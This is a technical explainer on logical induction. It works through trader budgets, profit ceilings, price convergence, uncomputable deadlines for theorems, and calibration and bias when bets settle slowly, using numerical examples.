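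The weights of all copies add up to 1. The copies of a single trader *k* have weights 2^(−k−1), 2^(−k−2), 2^(−k−3) and so on, which add up to 2^(−k). Once the trader has been down $1 in some plausible world, its first copy permanently stops trading, which leaves half of this weight. Once it has been down $2, the second copy stops too, which leaves a quarter, and each further dollar of loss halves the remaining weight again. A trader that needs to be able to lose *b* dollars can therefore act only through copies whose weight is 2^(−b) or less.

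The trader from the last section buys a share of "1 + 1 = 2" every day at 50 cents. If the proof arrives on day 10, the trader has been down at most $4.50, so its copies with budgets of $1 to $4 have stopped trading, and it has a sixteenth of its original weight left. If the proof took a million days and the price stayed the same, its remaining weight would be a decimal with more than 150,000 zeros after the point. The trader would exploit the market in both cases, but in the second it would have almost no influence on prices for an extremely long time.

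A more cautious strategy can avoid this. The list also includes programs that make the same bets with smaller stakes, or wait for earlier bets to settle before placing new ones. Each counts as a separate trader with its own place in the list, and it keeps its weight as long as its losses stay below a dollar.

### The profit ceiling

Each day, the algorithm passes TradingFirm's combined order to MarketMaker and adopts the prices that MarketMaker returns. Garrabrant and colleagues use two lemmas to prove that no efficient trader can exploit these prices. Lemma 5.1.3 shows that the trader that MarketMaker responds to, here TradingFirm, can't exploit the market, and its proof shows that the firm's gains stay below $1 in every world. Lemma 5.3.3 shows that if any efficient trader exploited the market, the firm would too, so no efficient trader can.

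The proof of Lemma 5.3.3 depends on the budgets. A copy with budget *b* can lose at most *b* dollars, and its weight in the firm is 2^(−k−b). In the worst case, all the copies together therefore cost the firm

Σ 2^(−k−b) × b = (½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) × (1 × ½ + 2 × ¼ + 3 × ⅛ + …) = 1 × 2 = 2 dollars.

So if one copy's gains had no limit, the firm's gains would have no limit either, because the other copies could reduce the firm's net worth by at most $2.

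The paper uses this only to rule out infinite profits, but the same two bounds also put a ceiling on finite ones. Let G be the net worth of copy (k, b) in some plausible world on some day. The firm's net worth is less than $1, and the other copies account for a loss of at most $2, so

2^(−k−b) × G − 2 < 1, and therefore G < 3 × 2^(k+b).

If a trader is tenth in the list, its copy with a budget of $1 can never gain more than 3 × 2¹¹ = $6,144. If the trader never falls to −$1 in any plausible world, the copy matches it exactly from day 10 on, so the same limit applies to the trader's own profits from that day.

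| Place in the list (k) | Budget (b) | Weight of the copy | Profit ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | 1/4 | $12 |
| 10 | $1 | 1/2,048 | $6,144 |
| 1 | $10 | 1/2,048 | $6,144 |
| 10 | $10 | 1/1,048,576 | $3,145,728 |

Limiting a trader's profit also limits how often the market can make the errors that the trader exploits. Suppose the trader in tenth place buys a share whenever some sentence costs 50 cents or less and the deductive process is about to prove it the next day. The trader gains at least 50 cents each time and is never down by as much as a dollar, so the market can make this error fewer than 12,288 times after day 10. The limit on errors is much lower if the trader reinvests its profits. If it treats its $1 budget as starting wealth and stakes 90% of its wealth each time, its wealth grows by a factor of at least 1.9 with each purchase. After 14 purchases its profit would exceed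 the $6,144 limit, so a market that includes this trader in tenth place can make the error at most 13 times.

The ceiling doesn't limit when these errors happen. In the discussion of *some criticisms of the logical induction paper*, a commenter named Vadim makes this point about a similar bound for a related forecasting method and compares it to the limits on total mistakes in online learning theory. In Vadim's bound, too, the trader's weight is in the denominator, so a trader far down the list can win many bets before the prices adjust.

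Rob, who wrote the criticisms, objects that on any given day only finitely many of the infinitely many traders have entered the sum, so knowing that a trader will eventually be unable to exploit the prices says nothing about today's prices unless we also know the trader's place in the list. The ceiling supports this objection, since for the millionth trader it has about 300,000 digits even if the budget is only $1. That trader also doesn't place its first order until day 1,000,000. The algorithm allows any computable order for the list, so a useful strategy could be tenth or millionth.

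### Every logical inductor is a market

The criterion for a logical inductor doesn't involve TradingFirm or MarketMaker, so a completely different algorithm might also satisfy it. Wentworth (2019) argues in *Markets are Universal for Logical Induction* that such an algorithm's prices could still have come from a market of traders with budgets.

The proof starts with a single trader, T, and a sequence of prices that T can't exploit. Wentworth adds a second trader, M, which represents the rest of the market and takes the opposite side of every trade T makes. If T buys three shares, M sells three. Their orders always cancel, so the market clears at the given prices.

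So far, this would work for any prices, including absurd ones. If "1 + 1 = 2" cost 50 cents forever, T could buy a share every day and M could sell it. Budgets rule this out, because M would lose 50 cents a day once the proof had arrived and would eventually run out of money. In general, M's losses are T's gains. If T has a limited budget and can't exploit the prices, its gains have an upper limit. M can then have a budget above that limit, so Budgeter will never need to reduce M's orders.

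The published lemmas show that if T exploits the prices, some budgeted copy of T does too. Wentworth needs the converse, which the lemmas don't cover, that if T doesn't exploit the prices, none of its budgeted copies do. This follows from the retirement rule. A copy that retires has placed only finitely many orders, so its gains are limited. A copy that never retires places the same orders as T and has limited losses, so if its gains were unlimited, T would exploit the prices, contrary to assumption.

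Wentworth extends the argument to all efficient traders at once and requires only that their budgets have a finite total. This limits the traders' combined losses, but M's losses depend on their combined gains. Even if each trader's gains are limited, the limits could grow so quickly along the list that their weighted sum is infinite. Choosing the weights after looking at the prices solves this problem. If a copy can gain at most G dollars, dividing its usual weight by 1 + G keeps the total gain of all copies below $1. The resulting weights may be impossible to compute, but the theorem is only that a suitable market exists.

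The theorem shows that any logical inductor's prices are consistent with a market of this kind, in which the budgets and the trader M can vary. It doesn't show that the market would arrive at those prices by itself. M reverses T's order at every price, so the market would clear at nearby prices too. Wentworth notes that a logical inductor doesn't have to run by simulating such a market.

In the original algorithm, as a comment under the post points out, no trader takes the other side of the firm's trades. MarketMaker does, and its total losses can never reach $1. This limit is the source of the $1 in the profit ceiling, and a higher limit would raise the ceiling on the other traders' profits. If M had a budget of $98 instead, with the usual weights for the other traders, the same calculation would give a ceiling of 100 × 2^(k+b), or $204,800 for the tenth trader's copy with a $1 budget.

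### Traders with unlimited money

Hobson (2023), in *What happens with logical induction when...*, asked whether traders with unlimited money could replace the deductive process. For example, one such trader could enforce the rule that the prices of a sentence and its negation add up to $1. If the prices were 40 cents and 50 cents, it would buy a share of each for 90 cents and be sure to receive a dollar. With enough money, it could keep buying until the prices added up to $1. Other traders could enforce the axioms of arithmetic in the same way.

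Infinite orders would break the fixed-point argument. Suppose a trader with infinite money believes a sentence is 60% likely. It would buy infinitely many shares at any price below 60 cents and sell infinitely many at any price above, so its order would jump at 60 cents. Brouwer's theorem doesn't apply to an order like this, and MarketMaker's rule can't add infinitely many shares to a price.

In reply to Hobson, Mark Xu guesses that the idea basically works if a family of traders with larger and larger finite budgets replaces each trader with an infinite budget. He adds that if the axioms contradict each other, either trading would not stop at any price, or the infinite orders would cancel and any price between $0 and $1 would work.

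A finite example shows why any price could balance infinite orders. Suppose one trader, certain that a sentence is true, orders K × (1 − *p*) shares of it at price *p*, and another, certain that it is false, sells L × *p* shares. Their orders cancel at a price of K/(K + L), which is 50 cents if K and L are equal and about 67 cents if K is twice as large as L. However large K and L become, the price depends only on their ratio, and two infinite orders have no definite ratio.

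Hobson asks what would happen if someone added a trader with infinite money that was convinced that Fermat's last theorem is false. Hobson's own proposal avoids infinite orders by letting the trader risk *n* dollars on day *n*. Each order is then finite, and MarketMaker can find prices as usual. But the trader's total losses have no limit, so the $2 bound in Lemma 5.3.3 may fail. Suppose the trader sells shares of the theorem at 50 cents every day, and better-informed traders buy them. Their orders cancel, so MarketMaker accepts the price, and the buyers gain 50 cents per share for as long as this continues. The buyers can therefore exploit the market even though the firm as a whole never makes a profit.

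A trader without a budget does no harm if something else limits its losses. For example, the trader that enforces the rule about negations never loses money in a world that obeys propositional logic, and the limits on other traders' profits still hold in such a world.

The same can be true of a trader with a fixed opinion about a sentence that the deductive process never decides. Suppose a trader without a budget buys the sentence below 60 cents and sells it above, in amounts that change continuously with the price. By its own 60% estimate, each of its orders has an expected value of at least zero, so its expected net worth can't be negative. It also can't gain more than $3 in any plausible world, because the firm gains less than $1 and the budgeted copies lose at most $2. If it gains at most $3 where the sentence is true, it can therefore lose at most $4.50 where the sentence is false. By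 the same calculation, it can lose at most $2 where the sentence is true. If the deductive process did decide the sentence, only one of the two cases would remain, and there would no longer be any limit on what the trader could lose in it.

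## When do prices converge, and how soon?

In a logical inductor, the price of every sentence converges to a limit, even if the deductive process never decides the sentence. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this by describing a trader that would exploit any price that kept swinging. They use similar traders to prove that theorems get high prices before their proofs arrive, and that the price of an undecidable sentence stays away from $0 and $1. Each trader's losses must stay within a limit, which takes some care to ensure. The proofs show that the pricing errors eventually end, but they don't establish how long this takes.

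### A trader that profits from swings

If the price of some sentence never converges, then there is a price *p* and a margin ε such that the price is below *p* − ε on infinitely many days and above *p* + ε on infinitely many others. For example, if *p* is 50 cents and ε is 5 cents, a trader can buy a share when the price is below 45 cents and sell it when the price is above 55 cents. The trader gains at least 2ε, or 10 cents, each time.

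The trader sees each day's price before it trades, so it doesn't have to predict the swings. Its program contains the values of *p* and ε. Even if nobody knows the right values, a program that contains them exists, and the criterion covers every efficient program. The trader owns nothing once it has sold its share, so it doesn't need to know whether the sentence is true.

This outline of the proof has two gaps. The trader switches abruptly between buying and selling, which the rules forbid, and it needs a limit on how many shares it holds. To show why the limit is needed, Garrabrant and colleagues describe a trader that buys 10 shares over several days and sells them, then does the same with 100 shares, then with 1,000. If it buys at 45 cents and sells at 55, it profits on every batch. But in the worlds where the sentence is false, it is down $4.50 while it holds the first batch, $44 while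 it holds the second and $439 while it holds the third. These losses grow without limit as the batches get larger, so the trader doesn't exploit the market.

The trader in the full proof never holds more than one share. Each day it orders

(1 − H) × L − H × U shares,

where H is the number of shares it already holds. L rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the price falls from *p* − ε/2 to *p* − ε, and U rises from 0 to 1 as the price climbs from *p* + ε/2 to *p* + ε. In the example, the trader starts buying at 47.5 cents and owns a full share once the price is below 45 cents. It starts selling at 52.5 cents and has sold everything once the price is above 55 cents.

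If the trader had made all its trades at exactly *p*, its cash would be −*p* × H. In fact, it does better than this by at least ε/2 on every share it buys or sells. So if V is the total number of shares it has traded in both directions, its cash is at least

V × ε/2 − *p* × H.

Since H is never more than 1, the trader is never down by more than *p*, or 50 cents. In a complete swing, the trader buys one share and sells one, which adds two shares to V and so at least ε, or 5 cents, to its cash. This is half the gain in the outline, because the trader may do most of its buying just below 47.5 cents and most of its selling just above 52.5. If the swings never ended, its net worth would still tend to infinity in every world. The trader would then exploit the market even under the stricter definitions proposed for constant prices, so the price has to converge.

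### Doob's upcrossing argument

Joseph Doob used the same strategy to prove that martingales converge. *Algorithmic randomness for Doob's martingale convergence theorem in continuous time* (2014) describes it as a betting account that gains while the price climbs from the low level to the high one, stays unchanged while the price falls back, and never goes below zero.

Doob's theorem assumes that the price is a fair bet, so a trader's expected profit is zero. A trader that buys below 45 cents and sells above 55 gains at least 10 cents on each completed upswing and can lose at most 45 cents on a share it still holds. The expected number of upswings is therefore at most 4.5, and the price has zero probability of swinging between these levels forever.

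A logical inductor's prices don't have to be fair bets in this sense. The criterion directly forbids the trader's unlimited profit, so the price of every sentence converges for certain, not just with probability one. *Lévy's zero-one law in game-theoretic probability* (Shafer, Vovk and Takemura, 2009) also does without a probability distribution over outcomes, and uses capital that is bounded below to prove a version of Lévy's law. In the law's usual form, the probability of an event determined by a sequence of outcomes converges, as the outcomes come in, to 1 if the event happens and to 0 if it doesn't. An undecidable sentence is different, because the deductive process never reveals whether it is true.

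Once prices have nearly converged, traders can exploit any inconsistency that remains. Suppose the deductive process has proved that A and B are not both true, and their prices converge to 40 cents and 30 cents, while the price of "A or B" converges to 60 cents. Every day, a trader can buy a share of "A or B" for 60 cents and sell one share each of A and B for a total of 70 cents. The payouts cancel out in every plausible world, so the trader gains 10 cents a day at no further risk. Garrabrant and colleagues use trades like this to prove that the limiting prices obey the laws of probability and that the price of every theorem converges to $1.

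### Theorems before their proofs

Provability induction is a stronger property than correct limiting prices for theorems, which a reasoner could get by pricing every sentence at zero until its proof appears. Suppose an efficient program writes one sentence a day, and every sentence is a theorem. Then the price of the *n*th sentence on day *n* converges to $1 as *n* grows, however long the proofs take to appear.

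In the paper's example, a slow computer program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but no proof covers all inputs at once. The *n*th sentence states that the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input *n*. This sentence is quick to write down, but proving it may require running the program, which takes longer as *n* grows. A logical inductor nevertheless comes to price the *n*th sentence near $1 by day *n*. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checked enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims to start trusting the rest.

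The proof uses a trader that repeatedly reinvests the same dollar. When the day's sentence costs less than 90 cents, the trader buys one share and waits for the sentence to be proved. The share is then worth $1 in every plausible world, so the trader has gained at least 10 cents and can use the dollar to buy again. It never has more than $1 at risk. If the day's sentence cost less than 90 cents on infinitely many days, the trader would make infinitely many purchases and exploit the market. The same argument works for 99 cents or any other price below $1.

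The trader also has to check whether a share has settled, which could take longer than its time limit allows. In the full proof, the trader runs the check for a limited number of steps each day and treats the share as unsettled until the check succeeds. This can leave the dollar idle for a while after the share settles, but the trader never spends money that is still tied up.

The trader may wait a very long time between purchases. Suppose the first sentence is proved on day 1, the second on day 10, the third on day 100, and so on. If the trader buys the third sentence on day 3, it gets its dollar back on day 100. If it then buys the hundredth sentence, it must wait until day 10^99. The market could misprice every sentence from day 4 to day 99 without losing anything to this trader. Garrabrant and colleagues note that they chose this trader to make the theorem easy to prove, and that a cleverer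 one would profit faster. The theorem holds even with the slower trader because the definition of exploitation has no time limit.

"Logical Induction" describes prices like these as correct "in a timely manner", meaning that for any margin, there is some day N after which the *n*th sentence's price on day *n* is always within that margin of the right value. The definition doesn't limit how large N can be, but it does ensure that the reasoner eventually keeps pace with a list that grows by one sentence a day. The reasoner can also keep up with faster lists. Applying the result separately to the odd and even sentences of a list of theorems shows that the reasoner eventually keeps up with two sentences a day. By a similar argument, it eventually keeps up with the first *n*² sentences by day *n*. A related theorem ensures that the prices then stay close to $1 on later days.

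### Spending a dollar at lower and lower prices

Non-dogmatism means that the price of a sentence with no refutation can't converge to zero. In the earlier example the price halved every day, so a trader could buy one share a day. To cover prices that fall at any pace, the trader in the proof buys only when the price drops below certain thresholds. It spends 50 cents when the price drops below 50 cents, 25 cents when it drops below 25 cents, and so on, halving both the threshold and the amount each time. Each purchase brings in at least one share, and without a refutation, there is always a plausible world where the shares pay out.

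The trader has to hold back money for the lower prices. If it spent its whole dollar at 50 cents, it would own two shares and have nothing left when the price reached 1 cent, so it could never be more than $1 ahead.

Garrabrant and colleagues sketch the proof this way, and the argument works. They count the full value of the shares, $1 + $1 + $1 and so on, as the trader's profit, without subtracting what the trader spent. It spent at most $1, so the profit is still unlimited. The full proof also makes the orders continuous. The trader starts buying its first share when the price falls to 50 cents and finishes by the time the price reaches 25 cents, and it buys each further share the same way at half the previous share's prices. A matching trader that sells shares ensures that the price of a sentence with no proof can't converge to $1.

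In the paper's algorithm, the profit ceiling also limits how low a price can fall. The tenth trader in the list, with a budget of $1, can never be $6,144 ahead. Suppose it buys up to 6,145 shares of a sentence as the price falls from 1/6,145 of a dollar to half that. The shares cost less than $1 in total, so the trader would be more than $6,144 ahead in the worlds where the sentence is true. From day 10 on, the price therefore can't fall below about a hundredth of a cent unless the deductive process refutes the sentence.

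Garrabrant and colleagues prove a general version of this floor for the limiting prices. If a sentence has no refutation, its price converges to at least

C × 2^(−κ),

where κ is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs the sentence, and C is a positive constant that is the same for all sentences. Each additional bit halves the floor. The proof sets aside up to 2^(−κ) dollars for each sentence. These amounts add up to at most $1, so a trader with a single dollar can buy any sentence that becomes too cheap.

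A similar method works for infinitely many sentences at once, such as the standard axioms of set theory. If a reasoner gave each axiom a probability of 50% and treated them as independent, the probability that they were all true would be zero. In a logical inductor that starts without these axioms, the price of the conjunction of the first *n* stays above a fixed positive number for every *n*, as long as the axioms are consistent. Otherwise a trader could spend $1 on these conjunctions at arbitrarily low prices, and its profit in a world where all the axioms are true would have no upper limit.

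### How many swings, and when

The profit ceiling also limits how often a price can swing. The trader that buys below 45 cents and sells above 55 makes at least 10 cents per swing. If it is tenth in the list and its net loss never reaches $1, its profit stays below $6,144, so there can be at most about 61,000 swings after day 10. The continuous trader in the full proof is guaranteed only 5 cents per swing, which doubles the limit.

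| Place in the list | Profit ceiling | Limit at 10 cents per swing | Limit at 5 cents per swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12 | 120 | 240 |
| 10 | $6,144 | 61,440 | 122,880 |
| 20 | $6,291,456 | 62,914,560 | 125,829,120 |

These limits are far above Doob's average of 4.5 upswings, mainly because the trader always bets on a single share. If it instead reinvests its profits, again staking 90% of its wealth each time, it multiplies its wealth by 1.2 whenever it buys at 45 cents and sells at 55. After 48 swings it would have gained more than $6,144, so if this trader is in tenth place, there can be at most 47 swings.

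None of these numbers limits when the swings happen. The price could swing 40 times in the first hundred days and then stay at 50 cents for a billion days before the next swing. Someone who had counted 40 swings would know that at most seven were left, but she couldn't tell from a long calm period whether the swings were over.

The speed of convergence matters if the reasoner has to act by a certain day. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, suggests using logical induction to price the sentence "my opponent will cooperate". An agent doing this needs a good price before it makes its own choice, and a limit on the total number of errors doesn't guarantee that it will have one by then.

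The same gap exists elsewhere in mathematics. Neri and Powell (2024), in *On quantitative convergence for stochastic processes*, point out that some sequences have a computable bound on their number of fluctuations but no computable rate of convergence. According to *Fluctuation bounds for ergodic averages of amenable groups* (2019), Doob's theorem has a similar limitation, because the information his inequality requires isn't enough to determine a uniform rate.

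A limit on the number of price swings also limits how far one has to look to find a long calm period. Neri and Powell call this second limit a rate of metastability. For example, if the price rises from below 45 cents to above 55 at most 61,440 times, it can cross between these levels at most 122,881 times, counting both directions. If the days are divided into blocks of 1,000, at least one of the first 122,882 blocks must contain no complete crossing, so a calm period of 1,000 days begins within the first 123 million days. The calculation doesn't identify the block, and the price can start swinging again afterward.

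### No computable deadline for theorems

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for any logical inductor whose axioms are strong enough to describe computer programs, no algorithm can compute for every theorem a date by which that theorem's price is guaranteed to converge.

Suppose someone had a program that computed such deadlines. It would take any sentence and any margin, such as 1 cent, and return a day. If the sentence was a theorem, its price would be within the margin of $1 on every day after that. It would then be possible to find out whether any given sentence has a proof, by running two searches at the same time:

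- The first search looks for a proof of the sentence.
- The second looks for a missed deadline, meaning a margin and a day after the deadline on which the price is still too low.

If the sentence is a theorem, the first search eventually finds a proof, and the second finds nothing because a theorem's price meets every deadline. If the sentence has no proof, its price converges to something below $1, say 97 cents. From some day on, the price stays below 99 cents, so it misses the deadline for a margin of 1 cent and the second search succeeds. Running both searches would therefore decide whether any given sentence has a proof. No program can do this for every sentence, because it could be used to solve the halting problem, so the program that computes deadlines can't exist.

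The argument depends on non-dogmatism. If prices of unproved sentences could converge to $1, the second search might run forever.

Every theorem has some day after which its price stays within a cent of $1, but no program can compute such a day for all theorems. For the same reason, no general method can compute the day N in provability induction. Provability induction covers programs that list the same theorem every day, so a general method for computing N would also give deadlines for single theorems.

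The same difficulty would arise without a market, for a reasoner that only copied down proved sentences, because there is no computable limit on the length of a theorem's shortest proof.

### The criterion allows any finite number of bad days

The logical induction criterion by itself does not restrict prices on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if two markets differ on only finitely many days, either both are logical inductors or neither is. In their example, a logical inductor remains one even if every price is set to zero on day 23, so that it gives 1 + 1 = 2 a probability of zero that day.

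The proof takes a trader that exploits one market and adapts it to exploit the other. Using the same program may not be enough, because a trader's later orders can depend on early prices. For example, it might buy as many shares each day as the price of some sentence on day 1. The adapted trader's program therefore contains the first market's prices for the changed days and uses them in place of the real ones. After the last changed day, it makes the same trades as the original at the same prices, so the two traders' net worths differ by at most a fixed amount. Since the original has limited losses and unlimited gains, the adapted trader does too.

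A market could therefore price every sentence at zero for a billion days and still be a logical inductor, as long as its later prices came from one. Its prices could instead swing between 40 and 60 cents throughout those billion days, far exceeding the limit of about 61,000 swings for the trader in tenth place. That limit comes from the tolerances and weights in the paper's algorithm. The logical induction criterion guarantees only that the number of swings is finite.

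### Running time

More computing time per day might make prices converge in fewer days, but little is known about this tradeoff, which Garrabrant and colleagues leave as an open question. They don't give a definite running time for their own algorithm, because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists the traders and tries out possible prices. They note that the limit on the traders' running time is adjustable. Allowing only traders whose running time grows with the square of *n*, for example, would make the algorithm faster, but it would miss patterns that take longer to find.

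A forum post, *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes*, shows that changing the limit on traders' running time is partly equivalent to changing which days count. If only an ordinary logical inductor's prices from days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on are kept, where the *n*th day in the list is 2^(2^*n*), they form a logical inductor that even exponential-time traders can't exploit. This is because an exponential-time trader's calculation for step *n* is short compared with the number of the day when it has to trade. If such a trader could exploit the selected prices, a polynomial-time trader could exploit the original market by doing the same calculation and trading only on those days, which the definition of a logical inductor rules out.

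A reader who checks such a market only on the listed days gets stronger guarantees, but those days are far apart, and the fifth is day 4,294,967,296. A market can meet the stronger standard on the listed days and still have arbitrary prices on all the others. There are infinitely many other days, so the result about finitely many changes doesn't apply, and the full sequence of prices may never converge.

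## How well calibrated are prices when bets settle slowly?

Provability induction applies to lists in which every sentence is a theorem. Most lists contain both true and false sentences, and a reasoner that can't yet tell them apart should at least set prices that match the proportion of true ones. Garrabrant and colleagues prove several theorems about when a logical inductor does this. The guarantees are weaker when bets settle slowly, because a trader with a limited budget can't correct a price while its money is tied up in earlier bets.

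### Calibration and bias

Prices are well calibrated if about 80% of the sentences that cost 80 cents are true, and the same holds at every other price. The Recurring Calibration theorem applies when an efficient program writes out one decidable sentence a day, meaning one that the axioms either prove or refute. Suppose that for infinitely many *n*, the *n*th sentence costs between 79 and 81 cents on day *n*. If the proportion of true sentences among these converges, its limit is between 79% and 81%. If it doesn't converge, it keeps returning arbitrarily close to some value in that range.

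Calibration alone is a weak requirement. Suppose half of the sentences that cost 80 cents are obviously true, and 60% of the other half are true. Overall 80% are true, so the prices are perfectly calibrated, but a trader that recognises the obvious ones can buy them for 80 cents and collect a dollar. Bias is a stricter measure, because it can be calculated for any part of the list:

bias = Σ wᵢ × (priceᵢ − truthᵢ) / Σ wᵢ

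The sums run from day 1 to the present. Here priceᵢ is the price of the *i*th sentence on day *i*, and truthᵢ is 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. The weight wᵢ, between 0 and 1, is how much the sentence counts. If the obvious sentences have weight 1 and the rest have weight 0, the bias is −20 cents.

An efficient program must be able to compute the weights from the day and the price history, using the same continuous formulas traders use for their orders. The weights must also add up to infinity, so that they don't just pick out a few early mistakes. By the Recurring Unbiasedness theorem, the bias under any such weights comes arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often. If the bias converges, it converges to zero, but the theorem doesn't guarantee convergence.

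### A million sentences with one truth value

Garrabrant and colleagues show how the bias can keep fluctuating even if the prices are right. They list sentences in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. All the sentences in a group state that the same digit of π is even, so they are either all true or all false. The Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast, gives the digit's position. The third group is about the 61st digit, and the position for the fourth is far too large to write out. A reasoner that can't predict such digits should price every sentence at 50 cents.

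The seventh group has a million sentences, and the first six together have only 111,111. Suppose the first six groups are false, the seventh is true and the eighth is false:

| Point in the list | Sentences so far | True so far | Bias at 50 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of group 6 | 111,111 | 0% | +50 cents |
| End of group 7 | 1,111,111 | 90% | −40 cents |
| Early in group 8 | 2,000,000 | 50% | 0 |
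| End of group 8 | 11,111,111 | 9% | +41 cents |

Each group makes up about 90% of the list up to that point, so the latest digit nearly determines the average. The bias passes through zero whenever a false group follows a true one or the reverse. Someone who checked the reasoner's record on most other days would conclude its prices were badly wrong.

One response is to judge each price in light of how the earlier sentences turned out. The paper rejects this because the first *n* − 1 sentences have 2^(*n*−1) possible combinations of truth values. Combining so many conditional probabilities into a price for the next sentence would be useless because of the small errors in them.

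The same pattern causes problems for methods that rank forecasters by their total score. In *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016) replace the digits with coin tosses and give each forecaster a penalty equal to the square of its error. A forecaster that always says 50% gets a penalty of 0.25 per prediction. A "gambler" that always says 100% gets no penalty when the sentence is true and a penalty of 1 when it is false. With the results in the table, the 50% forecaster's total penalty is about 277,778 by the end of group 7, while the gambler's is only 111,111. By the end of group 8, an opposite gambler that always says 0% has a much lower total than the 50% forecaster.

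Unless the forecaster guesses nearly every coin correctly, one of the two gamblers will be well ahead infinitely often. No forecaster can therefore bring its average regret down to zero, where regret is the extra penalty it has incurred compared with the best alternative in hindsight.

In a market, the gambler corresponds to a trader that buys one share of every sentence at 50 cents. In the example, it is down $55,555.50 after group 6 and up $444,444.50 after group 7. But the million shares in group 7 cost $500,000, which the trader would have lost if the digit had been odd, and the shares in group 8 cost $5 million. The stakes grow tenfold with each group, so no finite budget covers them all, and the trader's occasional large gains don't count as exploitation.

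A trader with a budget of $1 has to limit its total stake on the whole group. It can buy two shares of one sentence in group 7 or two millionths of a share of each sentence, and either way it risks $1 on one digit. A group of a million sentences therefore gives this trader no more evidence of mispricing than a single sentence does.

### Why the bias is certain only to return to zero

The proof of Recurring Unbiasedness uses a trader that would profit if the bias stayed on one side of zero. Suppose that from some day on, prices are always more than 10 cents too low on average. A trader that starts on day 1,000 buys about 1/20,000 of a share of each of the next 20,000 or so sentences, or one share in total. The average bias also includes the first thousand sentences, which the trader missed, but at 1/20,000 of a share each, they account for at most 5 cents. The trader is therefore at least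 5 cents ahead once all its bets have settled. If it could do this repeatedly, it would exploit the market.

A similar trader sells shares if prices stay too high. The bias therefore can't stay more than some fixed distance above or below zero forever. New sentences also change the average by less and less, so the bias can't keep jumping from one side to the other without coming close to zero.

This argument works only if prices are still too low on average when the trader finishes buying. In the example, the bias is −40 cents at the end of group 7. A trader that starts buying at that point first buys the 10 million false sentences of group 8, and whether it recovers depends on the next digit. It could make up for any loss by staking ten times as much on the following group, but that would require an unlimited budget.

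### Rationing a dollar among slow bets

The trader in the proof also has to decide how many such runs of purchases to start before earlier ones settle. Even if every bet is certain to pay off, a trader that makes too many at once can go ever deeper into debt. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a trader that spends $1 on a bundle of shares every day and can always resell it for $2, but must hold what it buys on day *n* until day 4*n*. By day 1,048,576 it has spent $1,048,576 and received $524,288. In any world where its remaining shares are worthless, it is down by $524,288, and this debt keeps growing.

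If the trader instead started with $1 and resold each purchase before reinvesting the proceeds in the next, it would have $2 on day 4, $4 on day 16 and $1,024 on day 1,048,576, without risking more than its first dollar.

The return-on-investment lemma turns this into a general method. It applies to a series of strategies, the *k*th of which makes no trades before day *k*. The size αₖ of a strategy is the total number of shares it buys or sells, and it has a return of ε if it ends up at least ε × αₖ dollars ahead in every world consistent with the axioms. For example, a strategy that trades three shares with a return of 10% ends up at least 30 cents ahead.

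Suppose that all the strategies have the same minimum return, and that one efficient program can run them all and calculate their sizes from the price history. If the market is a logical inductor, then according to the lemma, those sizes must shrink to zero. So the market can't keep offering opportunities of a fixed size with a guaranteed return, however slowly they pay.

To prove this, the paper combines the strategies into one trader with a budget of $1. After reducing any strategy that trades more than one share, the trader copies strategy *k* at the scale

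βₖ = 1 − Σ βᵢ × αᵢ,

where the sum covers the earlier strategies that are still open. A share can't lose more than a dollar, so βᵢ × αᵢ is the most that the reduced copy of strategy *i* can lose. If each strategy trades half a share, the amounts are as follows:

| Strategy | Already at risk | Scale | Newly at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | 1 | $0.500 |
| 2 | $0.500 | 0.5 | $0.250 |
| 3 | $0.750 | 0.25 | $0.125 |
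| 4 | $0.875 | 0.125 | $0.063 |
| 5, after strategy 1 closes | $0.438 | 0.563 | $0.281 |

The trader treats a strategy as closed once it is ahead by at least 2ε/3 of its size in every plausible world and has at most ε/3 of its trading left to do. Even if all the remaining trades lose, the strategy keeps a profit of at least ε/3 of its size. As in the proof of provability induction, a slow check only delays the next bet.

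Every strategy closes eventually, which frees most of the trader's dollar for new ones. If infinitely many strategies were larger than some fixed size, the trader would therefore make infinitely many worthwhile bets. Its profit would be unlimited, while its net loss could never exceed $1.

### Waiting for each result

The bias does converge to zero if the reasoner can learn whether each sentence with positive weight is true before it has to price the next one. This theorem, called Unbiasedness From Feedback, uses a deferral function *f*, which assigns to each day *n* a later day *f*(*n*) and can be computed in time polynomial in *f*(*n*). Only sentences on days *f*(1), *f*(2), *f*(3) and so on may have positive weight. These days must be far enough apart that a program can determine, in time proportional to *f*(*n* + 1), whether the sentence for day *f*(*n*) is true.

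The trader in this proof starts with $1. On each chosen day it buys a number of shares equal to a small fraction of its wealth, and it sells them on the next chosen day. By then an efficient program can determine whether the sentence is true, so a generalisation of provability induction ensures the price is close to $1 or $0. The trader can sell at that price even if the deductive process hasn't reached a proof.

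Suppose the fraction is 5% and every sentence costs 50 cents. The trader's wealth rises by 2.5% for each true sentence and falls by 2.5% for each false one. If the trader starts with $1 and 650 of the first 1,000 sentences are true, its wealth grows to about $1,325. If only 350 of the next 1,000 are true, its wealth falls to about 54 cents.

The trader never loses its whole dollar, and it can exploit the prices even if its gains are temporary. If the average price kept returning to 15 cents too low, say after 10,000 sentences and again after 100,000, the trader's wealth would reach a far higher peak each time, without limit. The bias therefore can't keep swinging that far. The same argument works for a bias of any other size, if the trader bets a suitable fraction of its wealth.

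The trader depends on adjusting its stake after each result. Suppose 1,000 sentences shared one truth value, and the trader learned it only after betting on the last of them. If it bought shares in each sentence at a price of 0.5, with a possible payout of 5% of its wealth, the shares would cost 25 times its wealth in total.

In the example with the digits of π, the weights can therefore include at most one sentence per group, and they have to skip most groups. After the fourth group, they can't include another sentence until there has been time to compute a digit whose position is too large to write out. The theorem still holds for these widely spaced days, but it constrains almost none of the prices the reasoner sets in between.

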